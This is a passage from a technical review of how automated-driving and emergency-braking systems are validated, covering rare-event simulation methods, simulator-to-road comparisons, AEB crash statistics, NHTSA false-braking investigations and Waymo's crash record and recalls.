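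The simplest way to estimate a rate is to draw scenarios at random from a model of normal traffic and count the failures. If each run fails with probability p, then N runs produce about Np failures, and this count typically varies by √(Np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(Np). To keep it down to ε, developers need

N ≈ 1/(pε²)

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 per cent takes 100 million simulation runs, which would contain about 100 failures. At ten seconds a run, one processor would need 32 years. The zero-failure bound, which applies when no run fails, requires only 3 million runs for the same probability, but it gives an upper limit and not an estimate.

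### Searching for the most likely collision

*Adaptive stress testing* uses a second reinforcement learner to search for failures. The driving system stays fixed while this learner controls conditions such as pedestrian movements and sensor errors. The learner is rewarded for causing a collision through events that are as likely as possible. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applied the method to an aircraft collision avoidance system. The method doesn't require access to the tested system's internal workings, so it can be used on a neural network as well as a written rule.

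Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at a target speed of 40 km/h. The car followed a written formula for keeping its distance, which they had adapted to stop for pedestrians in the road. At each step, the learner chose the pedestrian's acceleration and added errors to the position and velocity that the car measured. Its reward was

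- −ln(1 + M) for each step before the end of the run
- 0 for a collision
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian) if the run ended without one

M is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures how far the chosen events lie from the expected ones in standard deviations. A step with only expected events carries no penalty, and a step three standard deviations away carries a penalty of ln 4, or about 1.4 points. The penalty for failing to cause a collision is far larger, so the learner has to find a collision first and can then look for one that results from more ordinary events. The distance term in that larger penalty guides the learner in early runs, when it rarely causes collisions.

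Koren and colleagues compared deep reinforcement learning (DRL) with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible events and explores the promising branches further.

| Pedestrians | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | DRL: simulator steps | DRL: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m from the lane's centre | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m from the lane's centre | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
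| Two, on opposite sides | 1,610 million | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

DRL found more ordinary collisions in all three scenarios. The claim that it needed less than 1 per cent of the steps is wrong for the middle scenario, where it needed 43 per cent. The step counts for tree search are also the average for one search, multiplied by 100 to allow for repeated searches. A single search in the middle scenario found a collision after about 18,500 steps, far fewer than DRL used.

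That scenario also revealed a real fault. A reward of −1.7 means the pedestrian walked almost normally from the pavement into the road. The car hit them because it ignored everyone who was not yet in the road, and Koren and colleagues suggest extending its view beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, Koren and colleagues blame a pedestrian who turned towards the car. They propose using formal rules such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety to count only collisions for which the car is responsible. This could discard useful cases for an emergency brake, which should also protect people who make mistakes.

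The collision with the highest reward is not always the most likely one. Under the normal distributions the study assumes, two steps that each deviate by one standard deviation are 2.7 times as probable as one that deviates by two. Yet the two small deviations reduce the reward by 1.4 points, and the single large one reduces it by only 1.1. The result also depends on the pedestrian model, in which people walk at a steady speed on average, whatever the car does.

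This version of the method needed a new search for each starting position, although similar positions tend to have similar failures. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, developed the solver further to avoid this repeated work. Lee also describes a variant that searches for situations where one system fails and another does not. Developers who have retrained a braking system could use it to search for failures that the old version did not have.

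### Estimating a rate with importance sampling

*Importance sampling* simulates dangerous scenarios more often than they occur and corrects the result by weights. Let P(x) be the natural probability of scenario x, and let F(x) be 1 if the controller fails in it and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is

p = Σ P(x)F(x)

Multiplying and dividing each term by another probability q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

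p = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × F(x)

Developers can therefore draw n scenarios from q instead of P, give each failure the weight w = P(x)/q(x), and calculate

p ≈ (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)F(xᵢ)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out late in one crossing in 1,000. The developers simulate 1,000 crossings and make half of them late.

| Crossing | Natural share | Share in the test | Weight | Runs | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
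| Late | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 | 500 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 | 500 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, or one collision in 5,000 crossings, with a relative error of about 10 per cent. Random simulation would need roughly 550,000 runs for the same precision, because only one crossing in 1,000 would be late.

The method can also give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose the brake also fails in one ordinary crossing in 5,000, which doubles the true rate to 0.0004. In about nine tests out of ten, the 500 ordinary runs would contain no such failure. The estimate would then be half the true rate, but its calculated error would still be about 10 per cent. If one ordinary failure did appear, its weight of 1.998 would raise the estimate to 0.0022, more than five times the true rate. The average over many repeated tests would be correct, but developers normally run only one.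 *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which deals with rare outputs of language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

### The cross-entropy method

The ideal sampling distribution contains only failures, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, and a single run would give the exact answer. Nobody can construct this distribution without already knowing p and every failure, but the *cross-entropy method* approaches it in steps:

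1. Draw scenarios from the current distribution and simulate them.
2. Rank them by a measure of danger, such as the shortest time to collision (TTC), and keep the most dangerous 1 per cent.
3. Weight these by P/q and shift the distribution towards them.
4. Repeat until the dangerous group consists of the events of interest. Then draw a final sample and calculate the weighted estimate.

Suppose the TTC at which pedestrians step out follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 seconds and a standard deviation of 1 second, and the brake fails below 1.1 seconds. Only 0.19 per cent of random runs fall below that limit. The most dangerous 1 per cent of the first sample have a TTC below 1.67 seconds and average 1.33 seconds. If the program moves the mean to 1.33 seconds and keeps the standard deviation, 41 per cent of the next runs fall below the limit.

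Subset simulation also works through levels of increasing danger, but it estimates the probability of failure by multiplying the probabilities of reaching each level from the one before. A one-in-a-million failure can be the last of six levels, each reached by one in ten runs from the previous level. With 1,000 runs per level, or 6,000 in total, the relative error would be about 23 per cent at best. Random simulation would need about 18 million runs to achieve the same error. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of testing methods carried out with practitioners, found that companies already use such techniques. The practitioners named scenarios with many variables as the main difficulty.

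### Learned policies on a simulated motorway

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) applied the cross-entropy method to two learned driving policies on a simulated 2 km stretch of motorway in California. One policy used lidar and had learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning. The other was an end-to-end network that also used camera images. The method treats each policy as a black box, so it could test a learned emergency brake in the same way.

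Neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the five surrounding vehicles. The sampling program could change the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, as well as 404 network weights that affected their driving. The study aimed to estimate the probability of an accident, but it counted cases where the TTC fell below a threshold of between 0.14 and 0.25 seconds. The next table shows its results for the lidar policy at 0.14 seconds.

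| Method | Runs in the final sample | Dangerous runs per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Random simulation | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy method | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

O'Kelly and colleagues report a speed-up of 2 to 20 times, based on how many more dangerous runs their cross-entropy method produced. This speed-up doesn't count the 500,000 runs they used to find the sampling distribution for the lidar policy. Random simulation with all 600,000 runs would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of the cross-entropy method. The method did better with the camera policy, for which finding the distribution took only 20,000 runs. With a final sample of 50,000 runs and a threshold of 0.22 seconds, the standard error was 18 per million, compared with 46 for random simulation.

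The cross-entropy estimates may be too low. The study compares the two methods at four thresholds for each of two policies, and the cross-entropy estimate is lower in seven of the eight comparisons, twice by about two and a half standard errors. The thresholds overlap, so the eight results are not independent, and chance may explain the difference. Another possible explanation is that the sampling distribution concentrated on some kinds of dangerous event and neglected others, which would lower the estimates. Training had shifted the distribution towards situations in which the tested car was boxed in and the vehicles behind it were 20 per cent faster, which is useful to know when repairing the policy.

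### Dense reinforcement learning

Importance sampling becomes harder in longer scenarios because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. If a test doubles or halves the probability of each of 40 successive manoeuvres, the weights of runs can range from about a trillionth to a trillion. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* explains that many methods therefore handle only short scenarios with few road users. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing normal traffic at only a few moments avoids much of the problem.

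In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose when surrounding vehicles behave dangerously. These vehicles follow a model of natural driving, but at critical moments the network sets the probability that the most threatening one makes a dangerous manoeuvre. During training, each crash brings a penalty that grows with the crash's weights, so training favours traffic where the crashes that matter most to the estimate are frequent.

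Dense DRL trains only on the steps at which a crash is possible within about a second. In a preliminary task, where the network had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3 per cent of the steps. Ordinary DRL, which used all of them, failed to learn the task. Chae and colleagues addressed the same shortage of dangerous examples with a trauma memory, which repeated collisions during training.

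The main experiments measured how many tests it takes to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent at 90 per cent confidence. Random simulation reaches this precision after about 30 crashes.

| System and setting | Random tests needed | Tests with the trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car, 400 m of two-lane motorway | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated car, 25 km of three-lane motorway | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
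| Simulated car, roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The 400 m result has the best support. Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulations with natural traffic, and the crash rate agreed with the weighted rate from the trained traffic. Without the weights, the car crashed about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic. On the tracks, the random baseline can only be calculated, because nobody could drive 25 million tests. The speed-ups also leave out the simulation needed to train the traffic.

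One comparison shows that a badly trained sampler can hide failures. When the network learned from traffic that it controlled itself, the resulting test underestimated the true crash rate, even though the car had crashed increasingly often during training, which looked like progress. The version that worked collected its training data with a fixed policy.

The real car was a Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware, and the vehicles around it were virtual. A virtual car reflects no laser light, so the tests could not measure how well the Lincoln would detect a real one. The tests also varied only the road layout and the behaviour of other vehicles. To test an emergency brake this way, developers would first need equally good models of how pedestrians behave and how sensors fail.

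### Generated scenarios and images

Newer methods generate dangerous situations with diffusion models, neural networks that learn to turn random noise into samples resembling their training data. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) trains one to produce sequences of sensor errors that could make a simulated car fail at a junction with one other vehicle. The paper measures danger by the smallest distance between the two vehicles. Generating a whole sequence at once is useful for testing automatic braking because sensor errors often persist from one scan to the next.

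Most such demonstrations used simple driving models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing and diffusion-based sampling on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. Both methods found failures where random simulation found none. The researchers then used a statistical method to extract the patterns of sensor noise common to the failures, and used those patterns to reproduce the same type of failure in other scenarios.

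*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) uses one traffic model to plan a car's route and to create tests for other planners. To create a test, the program steers selected vehicles towards dangerous behaviour, such as cutting in or braking in front of the car, while keeping the traffic realistic. The tests exposed failures that standard benchmarks had missed. This is falsification, which finds failures without measuring how often they occur. Because steering changes how often each scenario appears, estimating a failure rate would require the ratio of each scenario's natural probability to its probability under steering.

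A camera-based brake also needs realistic images. *CriticalScenes* (2026) generates photorealistic critical scenarios for adapting driving systems. As with published track tests, scenarios used for adaptation cannot also serve as an independent test. New scenarios from the same generator can still measure the failure rate on the kinds of scenarios it produces. But if its pedestrians always slow down before turning back, a policy may learn to rely on this cue, and no test from that generator will reveal the fault.

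Retraining also makes the old sampling distribution less suitable, because that distribution concentrates on situations in which the old policy failed and the new policy may fail in others. Developers therefore need to search again after each retraining and reserve some simulation runs for random scenarios.

### Situations outside the model

Importance weights can correct the frequency of a scenario only if the test sometimes generates it. Feng and colleagues therefore require q(x) to be above zero for every scenario that can occur naturally and lead to a crash. Even then, the estimated rate is correct only for the natural model P. If pedestrians in that model never turn back while crossing, P is zero for every crossing in which one does, and the estimate omits those crossings. Under the SOTIF standard, developers should look for unknown hazards such as these.

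P plays the same role as the operational profile in Dong and colleagues' calculation, so errors in P matter even for situations the model includes. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that their method can still find dangerous scenarios when P is inaccurate. Their argument holds for falsification, but the estimated rate would be wrong.

Using recorded driving reduces the need to invent scenarios. In *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems*, Qian, Xu and colleagues (2026) select test cases from a very large study of everyday driving, aiming to find a set that resembles normal driving as a whole and also covers high-risk cases. The set still lacks situations that never occurred during the recordings.

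### Comparing the simulator with the real world

The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between how a controller behaves in simulation and on the road. According to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a simulator that is easier than reality creates false confidence, and one that produces failures that would not happen on the road creates false alarms. Only 61 of the 235 studies the paper reviewed used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor accuracy together with vehicle movement. Making one part of a simulator more realistic does not show that its test results agree with real ones.

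Brakes and tyres are the easiest part to check. Engineers can send the same braking command to the real and the simulated car, at several speeds on wet and dry surfaces, and compare how the deceleration builds up. Suppose the simulated car brakes at 9.8 m/s² without delay, while the real car brakes at 7.5 m/s² with delays, as Pan and colleagues assumed for their braking system. From 50 km/h, the simulated car stops in 9.8 m and the real one in 16.7 m. If a policy starts to brake 12 m from a pedestrian, the simulated car stops with 2 m to spare, but the real car hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. Engineers can also connect real brakes or a real control unit to a simulated road, so the test includes their actual delays.

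To check simulated sensor data, engineers can record a real scene with a pedestrian, rebuild it in the simulator and run the perception software on both versions. For braking, the software should detect the pedestrian at the same moment in each. Images that look alike to a person may still give different results, and Lambertenghi and colleagues note that the effect of visual differences on driving needs separate investigation.

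Human behaviour is harder to check. O'Kelly and colleagues cite a comparison in which driver models of the type they used matched recorded traffic in speed, acceleration, hard braking and other measures. But recordings of human drivers contain few emergencies, where behaviour matters most, and they don't show how people react to an automated car.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, measured the gap between simulation and reality using a real Lincoln running the Apollo 3.5 driving software. The car turned right at a junction and had to yield to a pedestrian dummy that started to cross, hesitated and walked on. The researchers built a detailed copy of the test track in a simulator and ran 1,294 versions of the scenario, varying when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they stopped. A run was unsafe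 if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2 per cent of the simulations.

They then chose seven versions for the track and ran them 23 times in total.

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 5 | 0 |

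The simulator was clearly useful for choosing track tests. If its results were unrelated to the track results, and the runs were independent, a split this uneven would occur less than 1 per cent of the time. The results are much weaker evidence that a car that is safe in simulation is also safe in reality. With one unsafe run in 15, the true share of unsafe runs could be as high as 28 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. In that run, the car came within 1.94 m of the pedestrian on the track, compared with 5.85 m in simulation.

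Some of the difference came from the test equipment, since a person started the dummy by hand. To separate this from the simulator's own errors, Fremont and colleagues simulated each of four track runs five times, using the timings recorded on the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the worst mismatch in position or timing and counts one metre the same as one second. The real and simulated paths differed by 5 to 11 units, while repeated simulations of the same run differed by only 1 to 4. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not fully model a slight slope.

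The gap includes perception, planning, steering and braking, so it doesn't measure the brakes separately. In the collision, the car braked and then repeatedly crept forward, and the perception software lost the pedestrian for at least a second. Even a perfect model of tyres and brake delay would not have reproduced that failure.

Developers can transfer a safety result from simulation to the road if they can establish an upper limit on the Skorokhod distance and add it to the required margin. Fremont and colleagues found their simulator too inaccurate for this. In Chae and colleagues' simulations, the car usually stopped about 5 m from the pedestrian, so a difference of 5 m or more between simulation and road would leave no margin.

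## What does evidence from the road show?

Road data includes the drivers, weather and worn parts that simulators and test tracks leave out. But researchers can't replay a real crash to see whether a different controller would have prevented it. They have to compare groups of vehicles instead, and the result depends on whether the groups are alike in everything except the system under study.

### Crashes with and without AEB

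*Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (PARTS, 2025) compares cars with and without automatic emergency braking (AEB). PARTS is a data-sharing partnership of carmakers and NHTSA, and the research organisation MITRE analyses its data. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles of model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE linked these records to police reports from 16 states and identified 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes.

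The police reports do not show how far each car had driven. PARTS therefore used *quasi-induced exposure*, which estimates how much a group of cars is on the road from crashes that the system should not affect. Its control crashes were those in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. The calculation is

effectiveness = 1 − (S₁/C₁)/(S₀/C₀)

Here S is the number of crashes of the type AEB is meant to prevent, C is the number of control crashes, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for cars with and without AEB. If, for every 1,000 control crashes, cars without AEB ran into a vehicle ahead 1,000 times and cars with AEB did so 500 times, the effectiveness would be 50 per cent. PARTS also adjusted for model year, driver age, light, weather, speed limit and other factors.

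| Reduction in crashes (95% confidence interval) | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running into a vehicle ahead, with AEB | 49.1% (48.5–49.7) | 55.3% (53.8–56.8) | 41.8% (36.2–46.9) |
| Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, with pedestrian AEB | 8.5% (3.6–13.2) | 7.9% (2.1–13.3) | 10.0% (1.5–17.8) |

For pedestrians and cyclists, "all crashes" includes only crashes with at least a possible injury. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so the first row shows the combined effect of the warning and the braking.

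AEB was less effective at preventing rear-end crashes in the dark and at dawn or dusk than in daylight, and less effective on wet roads and in bad weather. Its effect on all crashes also varied with the speed limit, but its effect on those with moderate or worse injuries did not vary significantly. For pedestrian AEB, PARTS found no significant differences between conditions, but the pedestrian sample was much smaller, so this is weak evidence that darkness makes no difference.

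The choice of control crash could make AEB look more effective than it is. A car that brakes suddenly, whether or not it needs to, is more likely to be hit from behind, and each such crash adds to C₁. If AEB raised these crashes by 5 per cent, the true reduction in rear-end crashes would be about 47 per cent instead of 49, a small difference, but the reduction in pedestrian crashes would fall from 8.5 per cent to about 4. PARTS defends its choice by citing a separate comparison that used the actual mileage of individual vehicles.

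Newer systems seem to work better. The reduction in rear-end crashes rose from 45.5 per cent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 51.6 per cent for 2021 to 2023. The study included too few deaths to estimate the effect on deaths alone. It also recorded only whether a car left the factory with AEB, so a car still counted as having AEB if the driver had switched it off.

The small effect on pedestrian crashes is a reason not to infer road safety from success in simulation. Chae and colleagues' learned braking system avoided every simulated pedestrian at a time to collision (TTC) of 1.5 seconds or more, but those trials did not include darkness, rain or missed detections.

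PARTS did not sort vehicles by how their software decides when to brake, or by whether they use a camera alone or a camera with radar, so its data don't identify any braking system trained by deep reinforcement learning (DRL). The halving of rear-end crashes is strong evidence that AEB is useful, but it doesn't support learned control in particular.

### Investigations of false activation

Investigators usually learn of false activations from drivers' complaints. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2017 to 2022 Freightliner Cascadia trucks after 18 drivers reported braking with no obstacle ahead. Some trucks slowed slightly, while others stopped in the traffic lane. According to The Trucker, a truck that NHTSA tested stopped for a steel plate on the road. The manufacturer, Daimler, replied that the plate does not represent real driving. But road crews lay such plates over trenches,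 and the US standard for cars now includes a similar test.

The inquiry has since grown. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) records its upgrade to an engineering analysis on 23 October 2025, covering about 250,000 Freightliner and Western Star trucks. By then NHTSA had 347 reports, of which 24 involved a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. These reports "may relate" to the defect, so they do not establish that false braking caused each crash. Land Line reported in November 2026 that the investigation was still active.

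Daimler says that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 mph (8 km/h). Braking at 8 m/s², a truck loses that much speed in less than 0.3 seconds, and a driver behind who needs a second to react would come only about 2 m closer. Most of these short activations would therefore be harmless to a driver who keeps a reasonable distance. But we can infer little from this about the longer activations, which are more likely to cause a crash.

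The trucks used four braking systems. Three versions of Detroit Assurance had similar failure rates, while Wabco's OnGuard, on the same models and model years, had a significantly lower rate of claims. This suggests that the cause lies in the sensors or software rather than the trucks or the roads, unless the fleets that bought OnGuard drive in different places or report fewer problems.

Complaints cannot show how often false activation happens, because few drivers report a brief loss of speed. There was about one complaint for every 720 trucks. If each truck had driven 500,000 km, that would be one complaint per 360 million km, but the true rate of false activation is probably much higher.

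In February 2022, NHTSA also began investigating complaints that Tesla cars using the company's partially automated driving systems stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, and more than 750 owners had complained by May 2023, according to MarketBeat (2023). These complaints concern braking while the system was driving, so they do not measure how often a separate emergency brake acts by mistake. Land Line also mentions a recent recall by the truck maker Paccar over automatic emergency brakes, but does not describe the fault.

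### Reinforcement learning for real roads

Researchers who want to use reinforcement learning on real roads usually apply it to the planner, the part of an automated vehicle that chooses its path and speed. One approach is *self-play*, in which many copies of the same policy learn by driving together in simulated traffic. The simulators represent traffic as vehicles and lanes instead of camera images, so they run fast enough to generate far more driving than anyone could safely collect on the road.

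*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes a project that aims to put such a policy on the streets of Tartu, Estonia. The project is modelled on Gigaflow, a system reported to drive more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents in which a car collided or left the road. By comparison, the RAND figures in the section on test mileage imply that human drivers in the US have a reported crash about every 850,000 km.

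This does not mean that the policy drives more safely than people, because the simulation had no camera errors and the same policy controlled the surrounding traffic. *SPACeR* (2025) describes divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play in the real world, because a policy that maximises its reward may behave in ways that human drivers can't predict.

Emergency braking shows how this could happen. Suppose two copies of a policy drive at 90 km/h with a gap of 16 m. The front one brakes hard, and the one behind brakes equally hard a tenth of a second later. The gap shrinks by only 2.5 m, so training does little to discourage sudden braking. If a human who takes one second to react were driving the rear car instead, it would hit the front car at 29 km/h, as in the section on safety layers.

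One remedy is to add some recorded human driving to the training. *SPACeR* instead uses a large model of human traffic to reward the policy for driving as people do. Either method should make the policy more predictable, but developers also have to check how well the recordings or the model represent people in emergencies, which are rare in ordinary driving data.

Crash statistics from driverless fleets cannot show how much reinforcement learning contributes to safety, because they cover complete vehicles, including their sensors, maps, planners and backup systems. A good record is evidence that the vehicle as a whole is safe. To credit the training method, researchers would have to compare planners trained in different ways in otherwise identical vehicles.

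### Driverless cars compared with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes they were in, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have over the same distance.

| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
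|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74–94% |
| Injury in a collision between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% | 94–98% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

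The counts in the first three rows follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. We calculated the intervals ourselves, applying exact Poisson limits to Waymo's count and treating the human rate as known. They therefore cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the human benchmark.

The benchmark comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas. It includes only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road where Waymo operates, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Quartz (2026) overstates how closely the two groups match when it says the comparison is with human drivers on identical routes.

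Front-to-rear collisions, the type most closely related to braking, show the smallest reduction in the table and make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Their total includes both crashes in which a Waymo hit the vehicle ahead and those in which another driver ran into the back of a Waymo. A high share of the second kind might reflect inattentive drivers, abrupt braking by the Waymo, or both, so anyone assessing the braking would need separate figures for the two kinds and the braking record of each crash.

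Some crashes provide almost no evidence about the controller. Waymo said that its car was stopped at a traffic light in Miami when another vehicle pushed a police car into it (CBS News, *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*). A comparison with human drivers should still include such crashes, because police reports of human crashes include them too.

Deaths alone are too rare to compare, and Waymo combines them with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even a fleet with no deaths over that distance would only just reach the 95 per cent bound, and one or two deaths would not show whether it was safer than human drivers.

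The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, did its own comparison covering about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there. A single city's result may therefore depend on which crashes and miles the analysts count.

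Nobody can make the same comparison for other fleets. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that companies must report their crashes to NHTSA but not their mileage, and that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage. So even the independent study relies on Waymo's mileage data.

### Objections to the comparison

Critics can object that "average human drivers" include drunk and distracted people, and people in old cars without AEB. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. In other studies, it has compared its system with a model of an attentive, unimpaired driver, and its insurance claims with those for the newest human-driven cars. Comparing with average drivers is reasonable for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it would not be enough under British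 law, which requires automated vehicles to match careful and competent drivers.

The benchmark also depends on a correction for unreported crashes. Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police, and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would still be 74 per cent, rather than 82. Waymo did not apply the correction to serious injuries or airbag deployments.

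Other differences between Waymo's driving and human driving are harder to adjust for. The benchmark does not account for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The comparison understates Waymo's advantage if its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, and overstates it if they do a smaller share. According to Quartz, analysts also object that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the results cannot support claims about unmapped roads. Nor can they support claims about driving in snow, because none of the five areas gets it regularly.

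Waymo also argues that it has driven far enough for a reliable result, even though human drivers cover billions of miles in the same cities. The precision of the comparison depends mainly on the number of crashes in the smaller group and the size of the difference. In an earlier example, Waymo had 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, while human drivers would have had about 117, and this difference was large enough to rule out chance. Waymo's argument is correct for injuries and airbag deployments, but not for deaths, because the expected number is still only about three.

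The total also combines different versions of the software. Waymo drove almost a fifth of the miles between April and June 2026. Subtracting the totals for the end of March leaves 27 injury crashes in those three months, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 before April. The lower rate could be an improvement, but 27 crashes are too few to be sure.

The number of serious injuries did not rise in the same period. That number may still change, because Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" when it does not yet have the police report.

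### Situations that validation missed

Two Waymo recalls in late 2026 covered failures that may not show up in such averages. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports that each recall applied to 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet.

One recall concerned a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

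The car had to recognise the hand signal and also retain it after losing sight of the officer. Chae and colleagues' learned brake has a similar limit, because its input covers only the last 0.4 seconds. If a parked van hides a pedestrian for longer than that, the network has no record that anyone was there. A test set in which people always stay in view would not reveal this problem, no matter how many runs it contained.

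Waymo began sending out a software update in mid-September, four months after the crash. At the previous quarter's pace, the fleet would have driven roughly 70 million miles in those four months. AutoSpies does not report how Waymo checked the update. A convincing check would replay the recorded encounter and then vary how long the officer stays hidden, the type of vehicle in the way and what the officer does next. It would also have to show that the car eventually moves when the officer waves it on, because a car that stopped forever would pass the other tests.

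The other recall followed 11 incidents between 1 October and 9 November involving closed freeway lanes. Several cars drove into an active construction zone, and one briefly used the hard shoulder to try to get round a police roadblock. According to Waymo, there were no injuries or collisions. California's motor vehicle department called the operations an imminent hazard and barred the cars from freeways. CBS News reports that Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere.

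In the SOTIF standard's terms, Waymo restricted the operational design domain before it had corrected the fault. This removes the immediate danger but proves nothing about the software. The case also shows the limits of the crash comparison, which excludes freeways from its benchmark and counts only collisions. It would therefore omit a car that enters a construction zone and hits nobody.

### Recording events and testing updates

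After a braking failure, investigators first need to know what the vehicle did. In *Information Request ID EA25006-01* (2026), sent to Daimler in April, NHTSA asked for the speed at the start and end of each stored event, the duration and strength of the braking, and which system commanded it. NHTSA also asked for the software versions, the thresholds for each stage of braking and any required false-alarm rate.

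If a trained network controls AEB, engineers would also need the network's inputs and the exact version of its weights. They could then rerun the network to reproduce its decision, and change one input at a time to find out what triggered it. The recorder also has to save data when the driver brakes hard, an airbag deploys or the time to collision becomes very short, because a recorder that saves data only when AEB acts would miss emergencies in which AEB did nothing.

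Before a new policy controls any brakes, developers can run it alongside the active one in *shadow mode*. Both policies receive the same inputs, but only the active one controls the car, and a computer records where their commands differ. If 100,000 cars each drive 40 km a day, together they cover 4 million km daily. At that rate, they would complete the 300,000 km test for false activations, described in the section on test mileage, in less than two hours, though such a short period would be a poor sample of the year's weather.

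Shadow mode is less informative about missed braking. Once the active policy brakes, the car slows down and the silent policy receives the inputs of a slowing car. If the silent policy then never commands full braking, it may have missed the emergency, or the danger may have passed. Engineers have to simulate what the silent policy would have done from the moment the commands first differed, which brings back the simulator's errors.

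In a *staged release*, developers install the update in a small part of the fleet first. Suppose the update contains a fault that causes a false activation every 20,000 km. In 1,000 cars it would cause about two a day, and 15 by the time the cars had driven a combined 300,000 km. In the whole fleet it would cause 200 a day. The developers should decide in advance how many events will stop the release, because it is tempting to explain away the first few. The first group of cars also needs to be driven in different climates and on different kinds of road, or the developers may miss faults that depend on those conditions.

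*Regression tests* check whether an update has broken something that worked before. Developers keep a library of past failures, near misses and ordinary situations, and run both the old and the new policy through all of them. They need to compare results in each situation as well as the total number of failures. For example, if the old policy fails in 50 of 10,000 situations and the new one fails in 40, the update may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 30 new ones. A split of 40 to 30 could easily be due to chance. If the new policy hits a pedestrian whom the old one avoided at 40 km/h, developers have good reason to hold back the update even though the total has fallen.

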